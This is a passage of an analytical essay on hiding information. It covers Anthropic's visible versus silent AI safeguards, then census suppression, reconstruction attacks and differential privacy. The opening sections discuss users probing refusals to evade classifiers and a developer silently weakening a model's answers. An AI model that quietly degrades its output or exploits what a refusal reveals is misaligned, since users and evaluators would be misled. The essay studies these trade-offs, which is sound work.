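Anthropic also explained its original choice in a statement that Willison reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

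### Whether to tell the user

This is a reasonable argument, and query auditing shows why. Users can learn from each visible fallback which side of the line a request fell on, and someone who wants to get past the classifier can use that information. Drawing the line far from the hazard makes the information less useful but interrupts more harmless work. A developer that gives no notice can draw the line close to the hazard and affect almost no one else. Anthropic's figures fit this pattern, with the silent restriction affecting 0.03% of traffic and the visible ones just under 5% of sessions, although the two units aren't directly comparable.

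Weakening answers silently works only while users can't tell a weakened answer from an ordinary bad one. That may be hard to sustain in programming, where a user can run the code and compare it with another model's. The weakening can also cause obvious failures. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the silent safeguards made the model's reasoning break down repeatedly, though the released version seems to have avoided the problem.

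Users who aren't told that an answer has been weakened may rely on it, whereas a notice would let them turn to another tool. Once Anthropic had announced that it sometimes weakened answers, anyone doing AI research also had reason to suspect that ordinary mistakes were deliberate.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Because they could see when this happened, they knew their results were incomplete. If the model had silently given weaker answers, they might have published misleading scores without realizing it.

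Notices also help the developer find its errors. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and uses the reports to narrow its safeguards. Users can't report an intervention they don't notice, so a silent safeguard's false positives are likely to go uncorrected for longer.

In this case, the argument for telling users seems stronger. Anthropic had already said publicly which subject was restricted, so a notice revealed only how the classifier had judged a particular request. That might help someone evade the safeguard, but it would be unlikely to lead them to a hazard they didn't know about. Silence would protect more if the subject were secret, but then users couldn't tell whether a developer was blocking information about weapons or blocking political criticism.

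### Narrower restrictions and charges for refusals

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) recounts that Fable 5 was unavailable for much of June because of American export controls and returned on July 1. On August 7, Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier. It had rewritten the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing. Fable 5 could now answer many more everyday health questions and support more clinical work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model, by then the newer Opus 5. Anthropic says that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed Fable 5's release by weeks or months.

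The update made the model more useful, but it probably also made each remaining fallback more informative. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the original fallbacks involved something hazardous, and that the update removed only harmless ones. Out of every 100 original fallbacks, 15 would remain, and 1 of those 15 would be hazardous. These numbers are invented, and a fallback would still be only a weak sign of hazard. But as a developer makes its classifier more precise, the refusals become more like the narrow secret list that revealed velmer.

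Anthropic has also begun charging users for requests that its biology, distillation or AI-development classifiers block before the model has produced any output. It says the purpose is "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". As of September 2026, its classifiers produced the fewest false positives in these categories. Cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage remain free. The rule also covers two less capable models, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

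The charge for short questions is tiny. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 1,000 refused questions of 100 tokens each would cost $1. The expense would be negligible for an audit the size of the one by Rager and colleagues, but noticeable for someone sending millions of requests or very long ones.

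## Blank cells in census tables

The U.S. Census Bureau has withheld numbers to protect people and businesses for about a century. Census tables are a good example of why it is hard to hide one fact among many related ones, because anyone can check the arithmetic.

### From missing tables to swapped households

The Bureau first had to protect businesses. A 1910 law made it responsible for preventing competitors from working out a business's figures from published totals, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Protections Evolve Continuously to Address Emerging Threats*. Since 1929 the law has also forbidden census employees to release data that could identify an individual, according to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023).

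Researchers who wanted to study neighborhoods lost some detail in the 1930 census, but not all of it. Jarosz (2023), of the Population Reference Bureau, writes that the Census Bureau withheld "certain tables" for small areas that year. The Census Bureau itself claims that it stopped publishing data for small areas altogether, because it had no way to disguise people's identities at that level. This seems too strong, since the National Academies traces published data for enumeration districts, which were about the size of a few city blocks, back to the same census, and data for single blocks in large cities back to 1940.

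By 1970 the Bureau was using computers to produce far more tables for far smaller areas. Some of those tables would have described only one or two households, so the Bureau withheld whole tables. Zeisset explains the main rule in *Suppression vs. Random Rounding*, an internal Bureau paper from 1978. If an area had fewer than five housing units, the Bureau published only the number of units. It applied a similar rule to people, and it withheld tables for small populations again in 1980.

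Most data users wanted to add blocks together into neighborhoods of their own choosing and had little interest in any single block. The gaps often made it impossible to calculate these totals. Some users added up the remaining numbers anyway and accepted totals that were too low by unpredictable amounts. The Bureau marked the gaps on its computer tapes with negative numbers, in the same positions as real data, so programmers had to write extra code to exclude them from their sums.

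The rule also failed to protect some people. An area with dozens of residents passed the test, but if only one was over 65, a table of ages might show that this person was 83. An area with a single family of five could also pass, because the rule was based on the number of people, and the Bureau would then publish the family's income.

The Bureau didn't explain the rule at first, because it thought doing so would make disclosures more likely. By December 1974 several sophisticated users had worked out the essential points for themselves. The Bureau then published the rule, partly for that reason and partly because the data were going out of date.

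In 1990 the Bureau began swapping records between households, which let it withhold fewer tables. Lauger, Wisniewski and McKenna (2014) describe how this worked in the 2010 census in *Disclosure Avoidance Techniques at the U.S. Census Bureau*. The Bureau looked for households that stood out, such as a family of a different race from all its neighbors, and exchanged their records with those of similar households elsewhere. It then made all its tables from the altered records. In one case that Jarosz calls infamous, the Bureau swapped the records of a white couple on Liberty Island, New York, with those of an Asian household, so the island's tables described people who didn't live there.

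Swapping left no blanks and kept the number of people and households in each area the same. However, users could no longer tell which details were true. The Bureau judged the errors to be small compared with other errors in the census, but it kept its evaluation confidential, so outsiders couldn't check.

The National Academies knows of no case in which an outsider identified anyone from the swapped tables. Ruggles and Magnuson, in *'It's None of Their Damn Business'*, find no documented case in more than 50 years of census data. This is a good record, but anyone who identified a neighbor would have had little reason to announce it. The Bureau still stopped using swapping for the 2020 census, after its own staff rebuilt individual records from the 2010 tables.

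### Four blanks for one number

The Bureau still leaves individual numbers out of many economic tables. This practice, called suppression, works badly if the Bureau leaves out only the sensitive numbers.

Suppose a statistical office counts the workers in three villages and considers any count from 1 to 4 too small to publish.

| Village | Farming | Fishing | Mining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
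| A | 12 | 3 | 20 | 35 |
| B | 9 | 14 | 11 | 34 |
| C | 16 | 8 | 7 | 31 |
| Total | 37 | 25 | 38 | 100 |

The only sensitive number is the 3 for fishing in village A. If the office blanks only that cell, a reader can recover it by subtracting the village's farmers and miners from its total (35 − 12 − 20 = 3).

If the office also blanks the 12 farmers in village A, the reader can use the fishing column instead, where 25 − 14 − 8 is again 3. If the office blanks the 14 as well, the reader can get the 12 from the farming column and then the 3 from the row. To stop subtraction from working, the office has to blank the 9 too.

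| Village | Farming | Fishing | Mining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | – | 20 | 35 |
| B | – | – | 11 | 34 |
| C | 16 | 8 | 7 | 31 |
| Total | 37 | 25 | 38 | 100 |

Leaving out harmless numbers to protect a sensitive one is called complementary suppression. Here it costs the reader three harmless numbers.

The totals still limit the hidden number. Each extra fisher in village A means one fewer farmer there, and one fewer fisher and one more farmer in village B. Village A can have as few as 0 fishers and at most 15, when it has no farmers left. So the reader knows that the sensitive number is from 0 to 15.

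The Bureau rarely used complementary suppression in the 1970 census. Zeisset notes that it sometimes withheld figures for just one block in a group, so a reader could recover them by subtracting the other blocks from the group's total. It also did not check the last remaining racial group. Subtracting a table of an area's Black residents from a table of all its residents gave figures for everybody else, even if that was one person.

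Adding more blanks doesn't always protect the hidden numbers. Cox (2009), in *Vulnerability of Complementary Cell Suppression to Intruder Attack*, gives a table in which every row and column has at least two blanks. A reader can still recover one of the hidden numbers, a sensitive 1, by adding up the blanks in two rows and subtracting the blanks in two columns, because all the others cancel out. Cox concludes that offices shouldn't choose the blanks by hand, or with software that imitates that approach, and should calculate the possible range of every hidden number before they publish.

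Hiding any item also requires hiding whatever determines it. This could apply to a language model that has lost one fact but kept others that imply it. The developer has a harder task than the statistical office because the facts in a model aren't connected by exact sums. The developer also can't list everything the model knows, so it can't calculate how precisely the missing fact could be inferred from those that remain.

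### What the choice of blanks reveals

The range from 0 to 15 assumes that the reader knows nothing about why the office blanked those four cells. If the reader knows that the office blanks cells only when at least one of them contains a number from 1 to 4, they can check for each of the 16 possibilities whether the office would have blanked anything.

| Fishing in A | Farming in A | Farming in B | Fishing in B | Would the office have blanked these cells? |
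|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 6 | 17 | No |
| 1 to 4 | 14 to 11 | 7 to 10 | 16 to 13 | Yes |
| 5 to 10 | 10 to 5 | 11 to 16 | 12 to 7 | No |
| 11 to 14 | 4 to 1 | 17 to 20 | 6 to 3 | Yes |
| 15 | 0 | 21 | 2 | Yes |

Only nine possibilities remain, 1 to 4 and 11 to 15. The office published the same numbers as before, and the reader ruled out the other seven possibilities by reasoning about the blanks.

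The reader can learn more if the office tries to lose as little data as possible. Suppose it always blanks four cells at the corners of a rectangle and, of the rectangles that cover every sensitive number, picks the one with the smallest total. The four cells it chose add up to 38. If village A had only 1 fisher, the office could have used the mining column and village C instead, for a total of 1 + 20 + 8 + 7 = 36. It didn't, so the number can't be 1. The same reasoning rules out 2 and 15, which leaves six possibilities: 3, 4 and 11 to 14.

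Wong, Fu and colleagues call this kind of reasoning a minimality attack. They argue that the known methods for publishing anonymized data all try to lose as little information as possible, and that this makes them vulnerable. *Matching Attacks on Non-deterministic Algorithms for Cell Suppression Problem for Tabular Data* (2022) makes a similar point about suppression. It describes an attack in which the reader compares the published blanks with the blanks that the same program would have produced for each possible table. If the program always makes the same choice from the same data, this comparison can narrow the ranges of possible values for the blank cells.

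This leak has the same cause as the one in query auditing, where denials leaked information because the auditor looked at the secret data before deciding whether to answer. The statistical office could avoid the leak by deciding, before seeing any numbers, never to publish jobs by village. Readers would learn nothing from that decision, but they would lose all nine numbers instead of four.

A developer removing hazardous knowledge would face a similar choice. The pattern of what is hidden reveals information, and it reveals the most when the developer hides only what it must. Keeping the rule secret is a poor substitute for a safe rule, since outsiders worked out the Bureau's rule from the published tables alone within about four years.

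### Estimates of hidden business figures

Invented tables show that suppressed values can be recovered, but not how well this works on real tables. The best evidence on real tables comes from business data, which statistical offices still protect largely by suppressing cells.

A business total can be sensitive even when it covers several companies. Suppose three bakeries in a county have sales of $100,000, $50,000 and $5,000, and the Bureau publishes the total of $155,000. The owner of the second bakery can subtract $50,000 and learn that the largest one sold no more than $105,000, which is only 5% above the true figure. The Bureau limits how close such an estimate may come. If the limit were 10%, the Bureau would print a "D", for disclosure, instead of the total, and then blank other cells to protect the hidden total.

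Cox argues that the office should keep even this limit secret. Suppose the limit is 20%, and a reader works out from other totals that a single company's hidden sales are between $80,000 and $150,000. Under the office's rule, the bottom of this range must be at least 20% below the true figure and the top at least 20% above it. A reader who knows the limit can therefore narrow the range to $100,000 to $125,000. But the limit may not stay secret, because readers can also use each such range to calculate how high the limit could be, and a national census contains a great many of them.

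Holan, Toth and colleagues (2008), in *Bayesian Multiscale Multiple Imputation with Implications to Data Confidentiality*, measured how accurately an outsider could estimate suppressed figures in the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports jobs and pay by industry and county. Their method used published totals to limit the range of each suppressed figure. It then used published figures from other quarters to estimate a likely value, since an industry's wages usually change gradually.

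The researchers made their estimates from public data alone, and staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics then compared them with the true figures. Accuracy varied greatly across the 11 sets of data. These five range from the most accurate to the least.

| Data set | Within 1% of the true value | Within 5% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 48% | 84% | 94% |
| 7 | 21% | 50% | 57% |
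| 2 | 0% | 5% | 50% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

In data set 7, which is typical, about a fifth of the estimates were within 1% of the hidden values and half were within 5%. In three of the 11 sets, every estimate was within 5%. The method did worst on data set 6, where the agency had suppressed the last two years of figures for two of the three industries, including their annual totals. This left the researchers with little data except the earlier years.

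The method also gives a range for each estimate, which helps an outsider without the true figures judge which estimates to trust. In all 11 data sets, the ranges contained the true values, but some were too wide to be of much use. One hidden wage total had an estimate of about $49,000 and a range from zero to $107,000. Another had an estimate of $22.0 million and a range from $21.7 million to $22.4 million, so an outsider would have known that the estimate was close to the true value.

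Holan and colleagues suggest that agencies run the method before publishing a table, to find hidden numbers that are easier to estimate than expected. The study's 11 data sets are too few to show how much of the census is at risk. But the researchers checked their estimates against the true values, which makes the study stronger evidence than most work on filling gaps in economic tables.

Much of that work concerns County Business Patterns, the Census Bureau's annual count of jobs by county and industry. In *1.5 Million Missing Numbers*, Isserman and Westervelt (2006) tried to fill its gaps because the missing data were holding back regional economic research. The Upjohn Institute, which studies employment, distributes estimates based on their approach. These researchers wanted the harmless numbers that the Bureau had hidden along with the sensitive ones, and had no interest in exposing a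 company.

*Imputing Missing Values in the US Census Bureau's County Business Patterns* (Eckert, Fort and colleagues, 2020) found that the Bureau had suppressed between 55% and 70% of the most detailed county figures, depending on the year. Until 2017, however, the Bureau gave a range for each suppressed figure, such as 20 to 99 jobs, and readers could often use the totals to narrow that range.

In 2010, for example, Autauga County in Alabama had 33 jobs in agriculture, forestry and fishing, of which 27 were in forestry and logging. The Bureau suppressed the count for the only other category and gave a range of 0 to 19 jobs, but subtracting 27 from 33 gives 6. The Bureau had altered the published figures by up to 2%, so the true number could have been 5, 6 or 7.

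Eckert and colleagues used a computer to apply all such sums at once, across every county, state and industry. They filled every gap from 1975 to 2016, taking about 20 minutes per year of data. Where the sums allowed several answers, the program chose the one closest to the middle of the Bureau's ranges. The researchers stress that their numbers fit together but may not be the true ones. Their work therefore shows that outsiders can complete the whole table consistently, but it is much weaker evidence that outsiders can recover any particular number.

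In 2017 the Bureau stopped listing an industry in a county at all if it had fewer than three establishments there, so a missing entry could mean two businesses, one or none. Eckert and colleagues could no longer apply their method directly, because they didn't know which entries the Bureau had hidden. Economists studying a small county also couldn't tell whether an industry was missing from the county or only from the table.

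## Rebuilding census records from published tables

Readers can sometimes work out confidential information from a table that has no blank cells. If two people live on a block and the Census Bureau correctly reports that their average age is 35, either of them can double that figure, subtract their own age and learn the other's.

Census Bureau researchers combined a huge number of published figures to rebuild a record for every person counted in 2010, then tried to match the records to names. The results helped persuade the Bureau to change how it protects census data. Critics argue that most of what the researchers recovered was no better than a good guess.

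### One set of people that fits

*Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data* (Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale, 2018) treats each published figure as a constraint on the hidden records. Its example is an invented block of seven people, including three men with a median age of 30 and a mean age of 44. There are 317,750 possible sets of three ages up to 125. The median means that the middle man is 30, and the mean then requires the other two ages to add up to 102, which leaves 30 sets. Figures for other groups on the block rule out more possibilities until only one set of seven people fits, which a laptop found in about two seconds.

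The fictional agency had already suppressed every figure that described only one or two people. When the researchers removed one more row, two possible sets of people fit the table instead of one. When they instead removed the separate rows for women and men, eight sets fit, but four of the seven people appeared in all eight, so a reader could be certain about those four without knowing which set was correct.

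### How much error prevents reconstruction

An agency could add small errors to the numbers it publishes, so that the constraints no longer lead to the true records. In *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved how large the errors would have to be.

Suppose a database holds one secret about each of n people, recorded as 1 or 0, such as whether they took sick leave. An outsider knows who is in the database and asks how many people in various groups have a 1. If bᵢ is person i's secret, the true count for a group S is

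q(S) = Σ bᵢ, added up over everyone in S

The database gives an answer a(S) that may be wrong by up to E:

|a(S) − q(S)| ≤ E

If the outsider gets an answer that is off by at most E for each of the 2ⁿ possible groups, any set of guesses that fits all the answers to within E is wrong about at most 4E people. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 50, the outsider gets at least 800 secrets right.

To see why, suppose the outsider's guesses wrongly give a 0 to more than 2E people. Those people form a group, so the outsider has an answer for it. The group's true count is more than 2E, so the answer must be more than E. But the guesses put the count at 0, which is more than E away from the answer, so the outsider would already have rejected those guesses. The same reasoning applies to people who wrongly get a 1, so there can be at most 2E mistakes of each kind.

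No agency could answer that many questions, because for 1,000 people 2ⁿ is a number with 302 digits. Dinur and Nissim therefore also proved a more practical result. If the outsider asks about randomly chosen groups, and the number of groups is only a modest multiple of n, the outsider can almost always recover the secrets of all but about

c × E²

people, where c is a constant. This is a small share of n whenever E is much smaller than √n. To prevent this kind of reconstruction, the errors must therefore be at least roughly as large as √n, which is 100 for a database of 10,000 people and 1,000 for a database of a million. Against an outsider with unlimited questions, they must be a fixed share of n.

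Errors of that size may still not protect everyone. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical database that calculates all its answers from a random half of the people. Nobody could reconstruct the whole database, but the answers could reveal everything about the people in that half.

The theorem doesn't settle whether real census tables are vulnerable. A census office chooses which counts to publish, and some kinds of counts reveal less than counts of random groups.

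### The simulated attack on the 2010 census

The Census Bureau tested whether records could be rebuilt from its own published tables. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports the final results.

For the 2010 census, the Bureau released only a 10% sample of individual records, and gave no location more precise than an area of at least 100,000 people. But it published tables for single blocks, some with just one resident, because it assumed that totals were much safer than individual records.

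The researchers tried to rebuild individual records from the published tables alone. They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables, and those 34 contain about 5 billion of the 150 billion figures published from the census. Each rebuilt record gave a person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not). For one block in Alabama, exactly one set of 16 people fits the tables.

Abowd and colleagues calculated how much two sets of records could differ if both fit the tables. In 70% of inhabited blocks, they couldn't differ at all. These blocks had 97 million residents, nearly a third of the population. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of the records could differ. An outsider could make the same calculation from public data and so would know which blocks they had rebuilt correctly. When the researchers left out two of the 34 sets of tables, the population of these blocks fell from 97 million to 83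 million, so using more tables would probably increase it.

For people over 21, the rebuilt records give age with certainty only to within a group, such as 25 to 29. Nationwide, 92% of the rebuilt records matched people's original responses when age was compared by group, but only 47% matched when it was compared by exact year of age.

The Bureau had also swapped some households' records before making the tables, so the attack could recover only the swapped versions. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (2025) points out that the rebuilt records still closely match the originals, because the Bureau swapped few households and kept many totals unchanged. The match was worse in blocks with fewer than 10 people, where only 74% of the swapped records agreed with the original responses.

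### From a record to a name

Reconstruction produces anonymous records, and reidentification connects one of them to a named person. Reidentification can fail even when the reconstruction is perfect. Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024), in *Escalation of Commitment*, imagine a block with ten non-Hispanic white women aged 22 to 24. An outsider could rebuild all ten records but couldn't tell which record belonged to which woman.

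To attempt reidentification, Abowd and colleagues needed a list of people's names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. They tried commercial data from around 2010, then a best-case list taken from the census responses, without race or ethnicity. They matched people on each list to rebuilt records by block, sex and age, and checked whether each record gave the person's true race and ethnicity. The attack was right about 68 million people (41% of those it matched) with the commercial list and 209 million (78%) with the best-case list.

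The main result is about a much smaller group of 3.4 million people. Each lived in a block where only one set of records was possible, was the only person there of their sex and age group, and differed from the block's most common combination of race and ethnicity. With the best-case list, the attack matched 2.4 million of them, and 2.3 million of those matches (95%) were correct. The commercial list covered only 908,000 people in the group. With that list, the attack matched 587,000 of them, and 560,000 of those matches (also 95%) were correct.

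In the best case, the attack was right about 68% of all 3.4 million people, though the paper's abstract could give the impression that the figure was 95%. Swapping seems to have protected most of the others, because the researchers couldn't match any more of them even with the Bureau's own swapped file. The researchers also used people's true responses to decide who belonged in the group. An outsider might be less accurate, because they would have to rely on the rebuilt records, some of which came from swapped households.

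### How the claims changed

The attack first received wide scrutiny in court. In 2021 Alabama sued to make the Bureau return to its older methods, and John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, defended the new ones. He reported in *Supplemental Declaration of John M. Abowd* (2021) that the attack had correctly identified 52 million people using commercial data and 179 million using the best-case list.

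In a second case that July, Abowd (2021) called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming" in *Declaration of John M. Abowd*. He added that an attacker using commercial data could be highly confident in the results after little extra checking. This is hard to reconcile with the April figures, in which only 38% of the matches made with commercial data were correct. Accuracy was 72% in blocks with fewer than 10 residents, but only about 3% of the population lived in them.

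A draft of the full study appeared in December 2023 as *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why*. The final version has a more neutral title but still concludes that the protections failed. Its national totals are higher than the ones Abowd gave in court, but the study now describes such rates as "difficult to interpret in terms of confidentiality violation". It makes a narrower, better-supported claim than the one in court, based mainly on the 97 million exact records and the 3.4 million unusual residents.

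### How well would random guessing do?

Much of the pressure for that change came from *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (Ruggles and Van Riper, 2021). The Bureau had reported that 46.5% of its rebuilt records matched a real person on block, exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper asked how many matches would occur by chance alone.

They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people whose ages and sexes followed national patterns. A randomly chosen age and sex matched somebody on a block 52.6% of the time. Giving everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block would be right 77.8% of the time, so they estimated the chance of matching on everything as

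0.526 × 0.778 = 40.9%

This is only about 6 percentage points below the Bureau's result. The attack also got more matches in large blocks than in small ones, which is the opposite of what a working reconstruction should do. Chance matches are more common in large blocks because a large block is more likely to include someone of any given age and sex.

Abowd and colleagues reply that this method of counting inflates the number of matches from guessing. The simulation counts a guess as correct if it fits anyone on the block, so one real resident can match many guesses. In the Bureau's comparison, each resident can match only one record.

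The comparison also depends heavily on exact age, where the attack is weakest. In blocks with fewer than 10 people, the attack matched just over 20% of records on all the characteristics. Ruggles and Van Riper think this is about what someone would get by picking a year at random from the right five-year age group. But that person would already need the right age group, sex, race and ethnicity, which Ruggles and Van Riper agree a published table gives almost perfectly. In the same small blocks, their random guesses got age and sex right only 2.6% of the time. Chance therefore explains much of the original national figure, but not what the tables reveal about small blocks.

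### Is it a breach to guess the majority?

*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) compares the attack with a simple guess. Anyone who knows a person's address can look up the most common race and ethnicity on that block and assume that the person shares it. This guess covers 98% of people and is right about 75% of the time. The version of the attack that Abowd described in court was also right only about 75% of the time, even though it required knowing the person's age and sex as well as their address.

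Francis's method worked just as well on a version of the 2010 tables with the Bureau's new protections. The Bureau says in its handbook that it intends to allow such guesses. If these guesses are harmless, then matching their success rate doesn't show that the old tables were unsafe, and if they are a breach, the new tables are unsafe too.

Abowd and colleagues accept that guessing the majority does about as well nationally. They argue that such a guess is not a breach, and give the example of a woman in Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of residents are white. An outsider could guess with 96.7% confidence that she is white even if she had never returned her census form, because the guess relies on her neighbors' responses and doesn't expose hers.

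A breach occurs when the outsider learns something about a person only because that person's own record went into the tables. Ideally, the researchers would remove one person, remake all the tables, rerun the attack, and repeat this for everyone in the country. That would take far too much computing, so they looked at people whose responses are hard to guess from their neighbors' responses. Suppose nine residents of a block are white and one is Asian. Without the Asian resident's record, the table would show nine white people, and an outsider would have no reason to guess that the tenth was Asian.

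The table shows how often each method was right with the best-case list. The last column covers the 2.4 million unusual residents whom the attack matched.

| Method | Everyone matched | Unusual residents matched |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt records | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Guessing the block's majority | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Guessing in proportion to the block's population | 66.3% | 20.2% |

The 2.5% is not very informative, because guessing the majority is bound to fail for people who aren't in it. The 20.2% is a fairer comparison. But neither guess uses people's names, which the outsider has and which often give some indication of race or ethnicity. Using names would narrow the gap, but they would have to be extremely informative to close it.

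Muralidhar and Ruggles object that the Bureau's way of confirming its matches was circular. If an outsider assigned ten names at random to the ten identical women, the Bureau would count all ten as confirmed, although the outsider had not told the women apart. They calculate that only 17.4% of people are unique by sex and age group, so most of the matches were arbitrary. This is a good objection to the national totals, but it is much weaker against the result for the unusual residents, because each of them was the only person of that sex and age group on the block.

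### No documented victims

Muralidhar and Ruggles also note that no one has documented a reidentification from census tables. Ruggles and Van Riper doubt that anyone would try, arguing that an intruder could not tell which rebuilt records were right. Voter registration and property records also often contain the same basic facts.

The later work answers the last of these points, since an outsider can check from public data that only one set of records fits a block. On the lack of victims, Abowd replied in court that an agency must assume, as in cybersecurity, that attackers are clever enough to verify what they find. He also argued that a failed simulated attack shows only that one method failed. This reasoning is sensible for designing protection, but it doesn't show how likely a real attack is.

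The critics also dispute the Bureau's claim that advances in computing created the danger. Muralidhar and Ruggles show that simple arithmetic on a few tables can rebuild the records, with ages in broader groups, for everyone in 88% of inhabited blocks. They ask why the Bureau published those tables if it thought such records were dangerous. Abowd and colleagues say that the simplicity of some reconstructions makes the attack more worrying, because more people could carry it out. The ease of reconstruction seems to weaken the Bureau's explanation, but it also seems to make the Bureau's warning more serious.

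The sensitivity of the exposed facts also matters. Abowd and colleagues say they used race and ethnicity only as an example, and that a similar attack might reveal that a couple is in a same-sex marriage or that a child is adopted. Muralidhar and Ruggles reply that the tables don't break down family relationships by age, sex and race for each block, so many different sets of records would probably fit them. The Bureau has published no reconstruction that includes relationships, so the danger to these more sensitive facts is still unproven.

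### Subtracting what an outsider could already guess

Both sides now compare the attack with guessing, which the Bureau's early claims did not. The size of a leak about one person is

P(correct guess with the person's record in the data) − P(correct guess without it)

The percentages that Abowd first gave in court correspond only to the first term. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* calls this term absolute risk, meaning how certain an outsider can be, whatever the reason. If the figures in the table stand in roughly for the second term, the attack gained 1.3 percentage points over the best guess for everyone matched, and 75 points for the unusual residents. The critics were right that the national figures needed a baseline, but the national average also hid a large leak affecting a small group.

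The same subtraction is necessary when someone claims that a language model still reveals what its developer removed. Suppose a researcher removes 100 drink recipes from a model, and 80 of them have honey as the main ingredient. Outsiders who study the model then name the right main ingredient for 82 of the drinks, but someone who had never used the model could get 80 right by answering "honey" every time. The researcher should look separately at the 20 drinks with a different main ingredient, because that guess would be wrong for all of them.

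## Adding noise instead of leaving gaps

After its own researchers rebuilt individual records from the 2010 census tables, the Census Bureau protected the 2020 census by deliberately publishing slightly inaccurate numbers. Statisticians call this noise infusion, which means slightly altering data or statistics, often at random, before publication. An older form of noise infusion swaps households' records. The 2020 method followed differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change what an agency publishes.

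Noise leaves no gap for an outsider to notice, so an AI developer might hope to use it too. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned all use of noise in census statistics.

### A limit on what one record can change

Suppose an agency holds a data set D, and D′ is the same data set without one person. Because the agency adds random noise, it could publish many different results from the same data. Its method M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results R,

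P(M(D) ∈ R) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ R)

and the same is true with D and D′ exchanged. In words, no result can be much more likely with the person's record than without it. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets how much more likely. If ε is 0, the two probabilities are always equal, so the results reveal nothing about anyone, or about anything else. Larger values permit more accurate results and weaker protection.

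Suppose 3 people in a village fish, including Mara. A neighbor knows that the other two fish and thinks there is a 50% chance that Mara does. If the agency publishes the exact count, the neighbor can be certain that she does.

Suppose the agency adds noise with an ε of 0.69, which makes e^ε equal to 2. In a common method, the published count is exact a third of the time, and each further step from the true count is half as likely as the one before. The agency therefore publishes 3 with a probability of 1/3, 2 or 4 with a probability of 1/6 each, and so on. If Mara didn't fish, the true count would be 2, and these probabilities would all shift down by one number. Every possible result would be either twice as likely or half as likely. The neighbor can't become more than 67% confident that Mara fishes, whatever number the agency publishes.

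| ε | Chance that the count is exact | Average error | Highest confidence from a 50% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 10 | 52% |
| 0.69 | 33% | 1.3 | 67% |
| 2 | 76% | 0.3 | 88% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.01 | 99% |

Each new figure published about the same people weakens the protection, because the values of ε add up. If the agency published the village's count ten times, with fresh noise each time, the neighbor could average the results and become up to 99.9% confident. An agency therefore has to choose a total ε in advance and divide it among all its tables.

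### How the 2020 census used it

The Bureau divided its total among several levels of geography, from the whole country down to single blocks, and added noise to the counts at each level. It then adjusted the counts so that none was negative and those for smaller areas added up to those for larger ones. The state populations that determine seats in Congress stayed exact, but the detailed data for drawing voting districts did not, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

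The Bureau set a total ε of about 17 for the people in those district data. This is a weak guarantee in the worst case, since e^17 is more than 20 million. But the Bureau divided that total among a huge number of figures, so many counts for single blocks were still noticeably wrong.

The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau tried several ways to stop the reconstruction and picked differential privacy because it kept the statistics most useful. The Bureau chose the exact settings for the same reason and did not prioritize strong provable guarantees.

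### One rule for every figure

Suppression and swapping single out particular cells or households, but under differential privacy the agency applies the same kind of noise to a count whether or not it is sensitive. A reader who sees a 4 learns nothing from the fact that the agency added noise, because it added noise to the neighboring figures too.

The rule doesn't depend on the secret data, so the agency can publish it without weakening the protection. Simulatable denials are safe for the same reason. Publishing the rule also lets users work out how large the errors are likely to be, which they couldn't do with swapping.

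The noise distorts counts for small places the most. An average error of 1.3 is nearly half of a count of 3 but makes no practical difference to a count of 3,000. The errors partly cancel when users add areas together. With an ε of 0.69 for each count, the total for 100 villages would typically be off by about 20, which is less than 1% if each village has 30 people. This is much better than the 1970 tables, whose gaps left some users with totals that were always too low.

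Desfontaines concedes that the 2020 figures were less accurate than those of 2010. The inaccuracy was also more visible, so demographers could no longer ignore that their data was noisy. Some of the anger at the new system was probably about errors that had always been there. Still, early tests alarmed many people who needed the district data. Alabama sued, but the lawsuit didn't stop the Bureau from using the system.

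### The Commerce Department's ban

On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department issued order DAO 216-26, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), which covers new statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). Its preferred form of protection is coarsening, which means publishing less detail by rounding, grouping or giving ranges. The agencies may suppress numbers only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would ruin a statistic. They may not use noise infusion.

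The order defines noise infusion as adding random values to data. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, last revised in August 2026, interprets this to include swapping and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones). The ban doesn't affect statistics that are already public, and researchers who publish under their own names may still use other methods.

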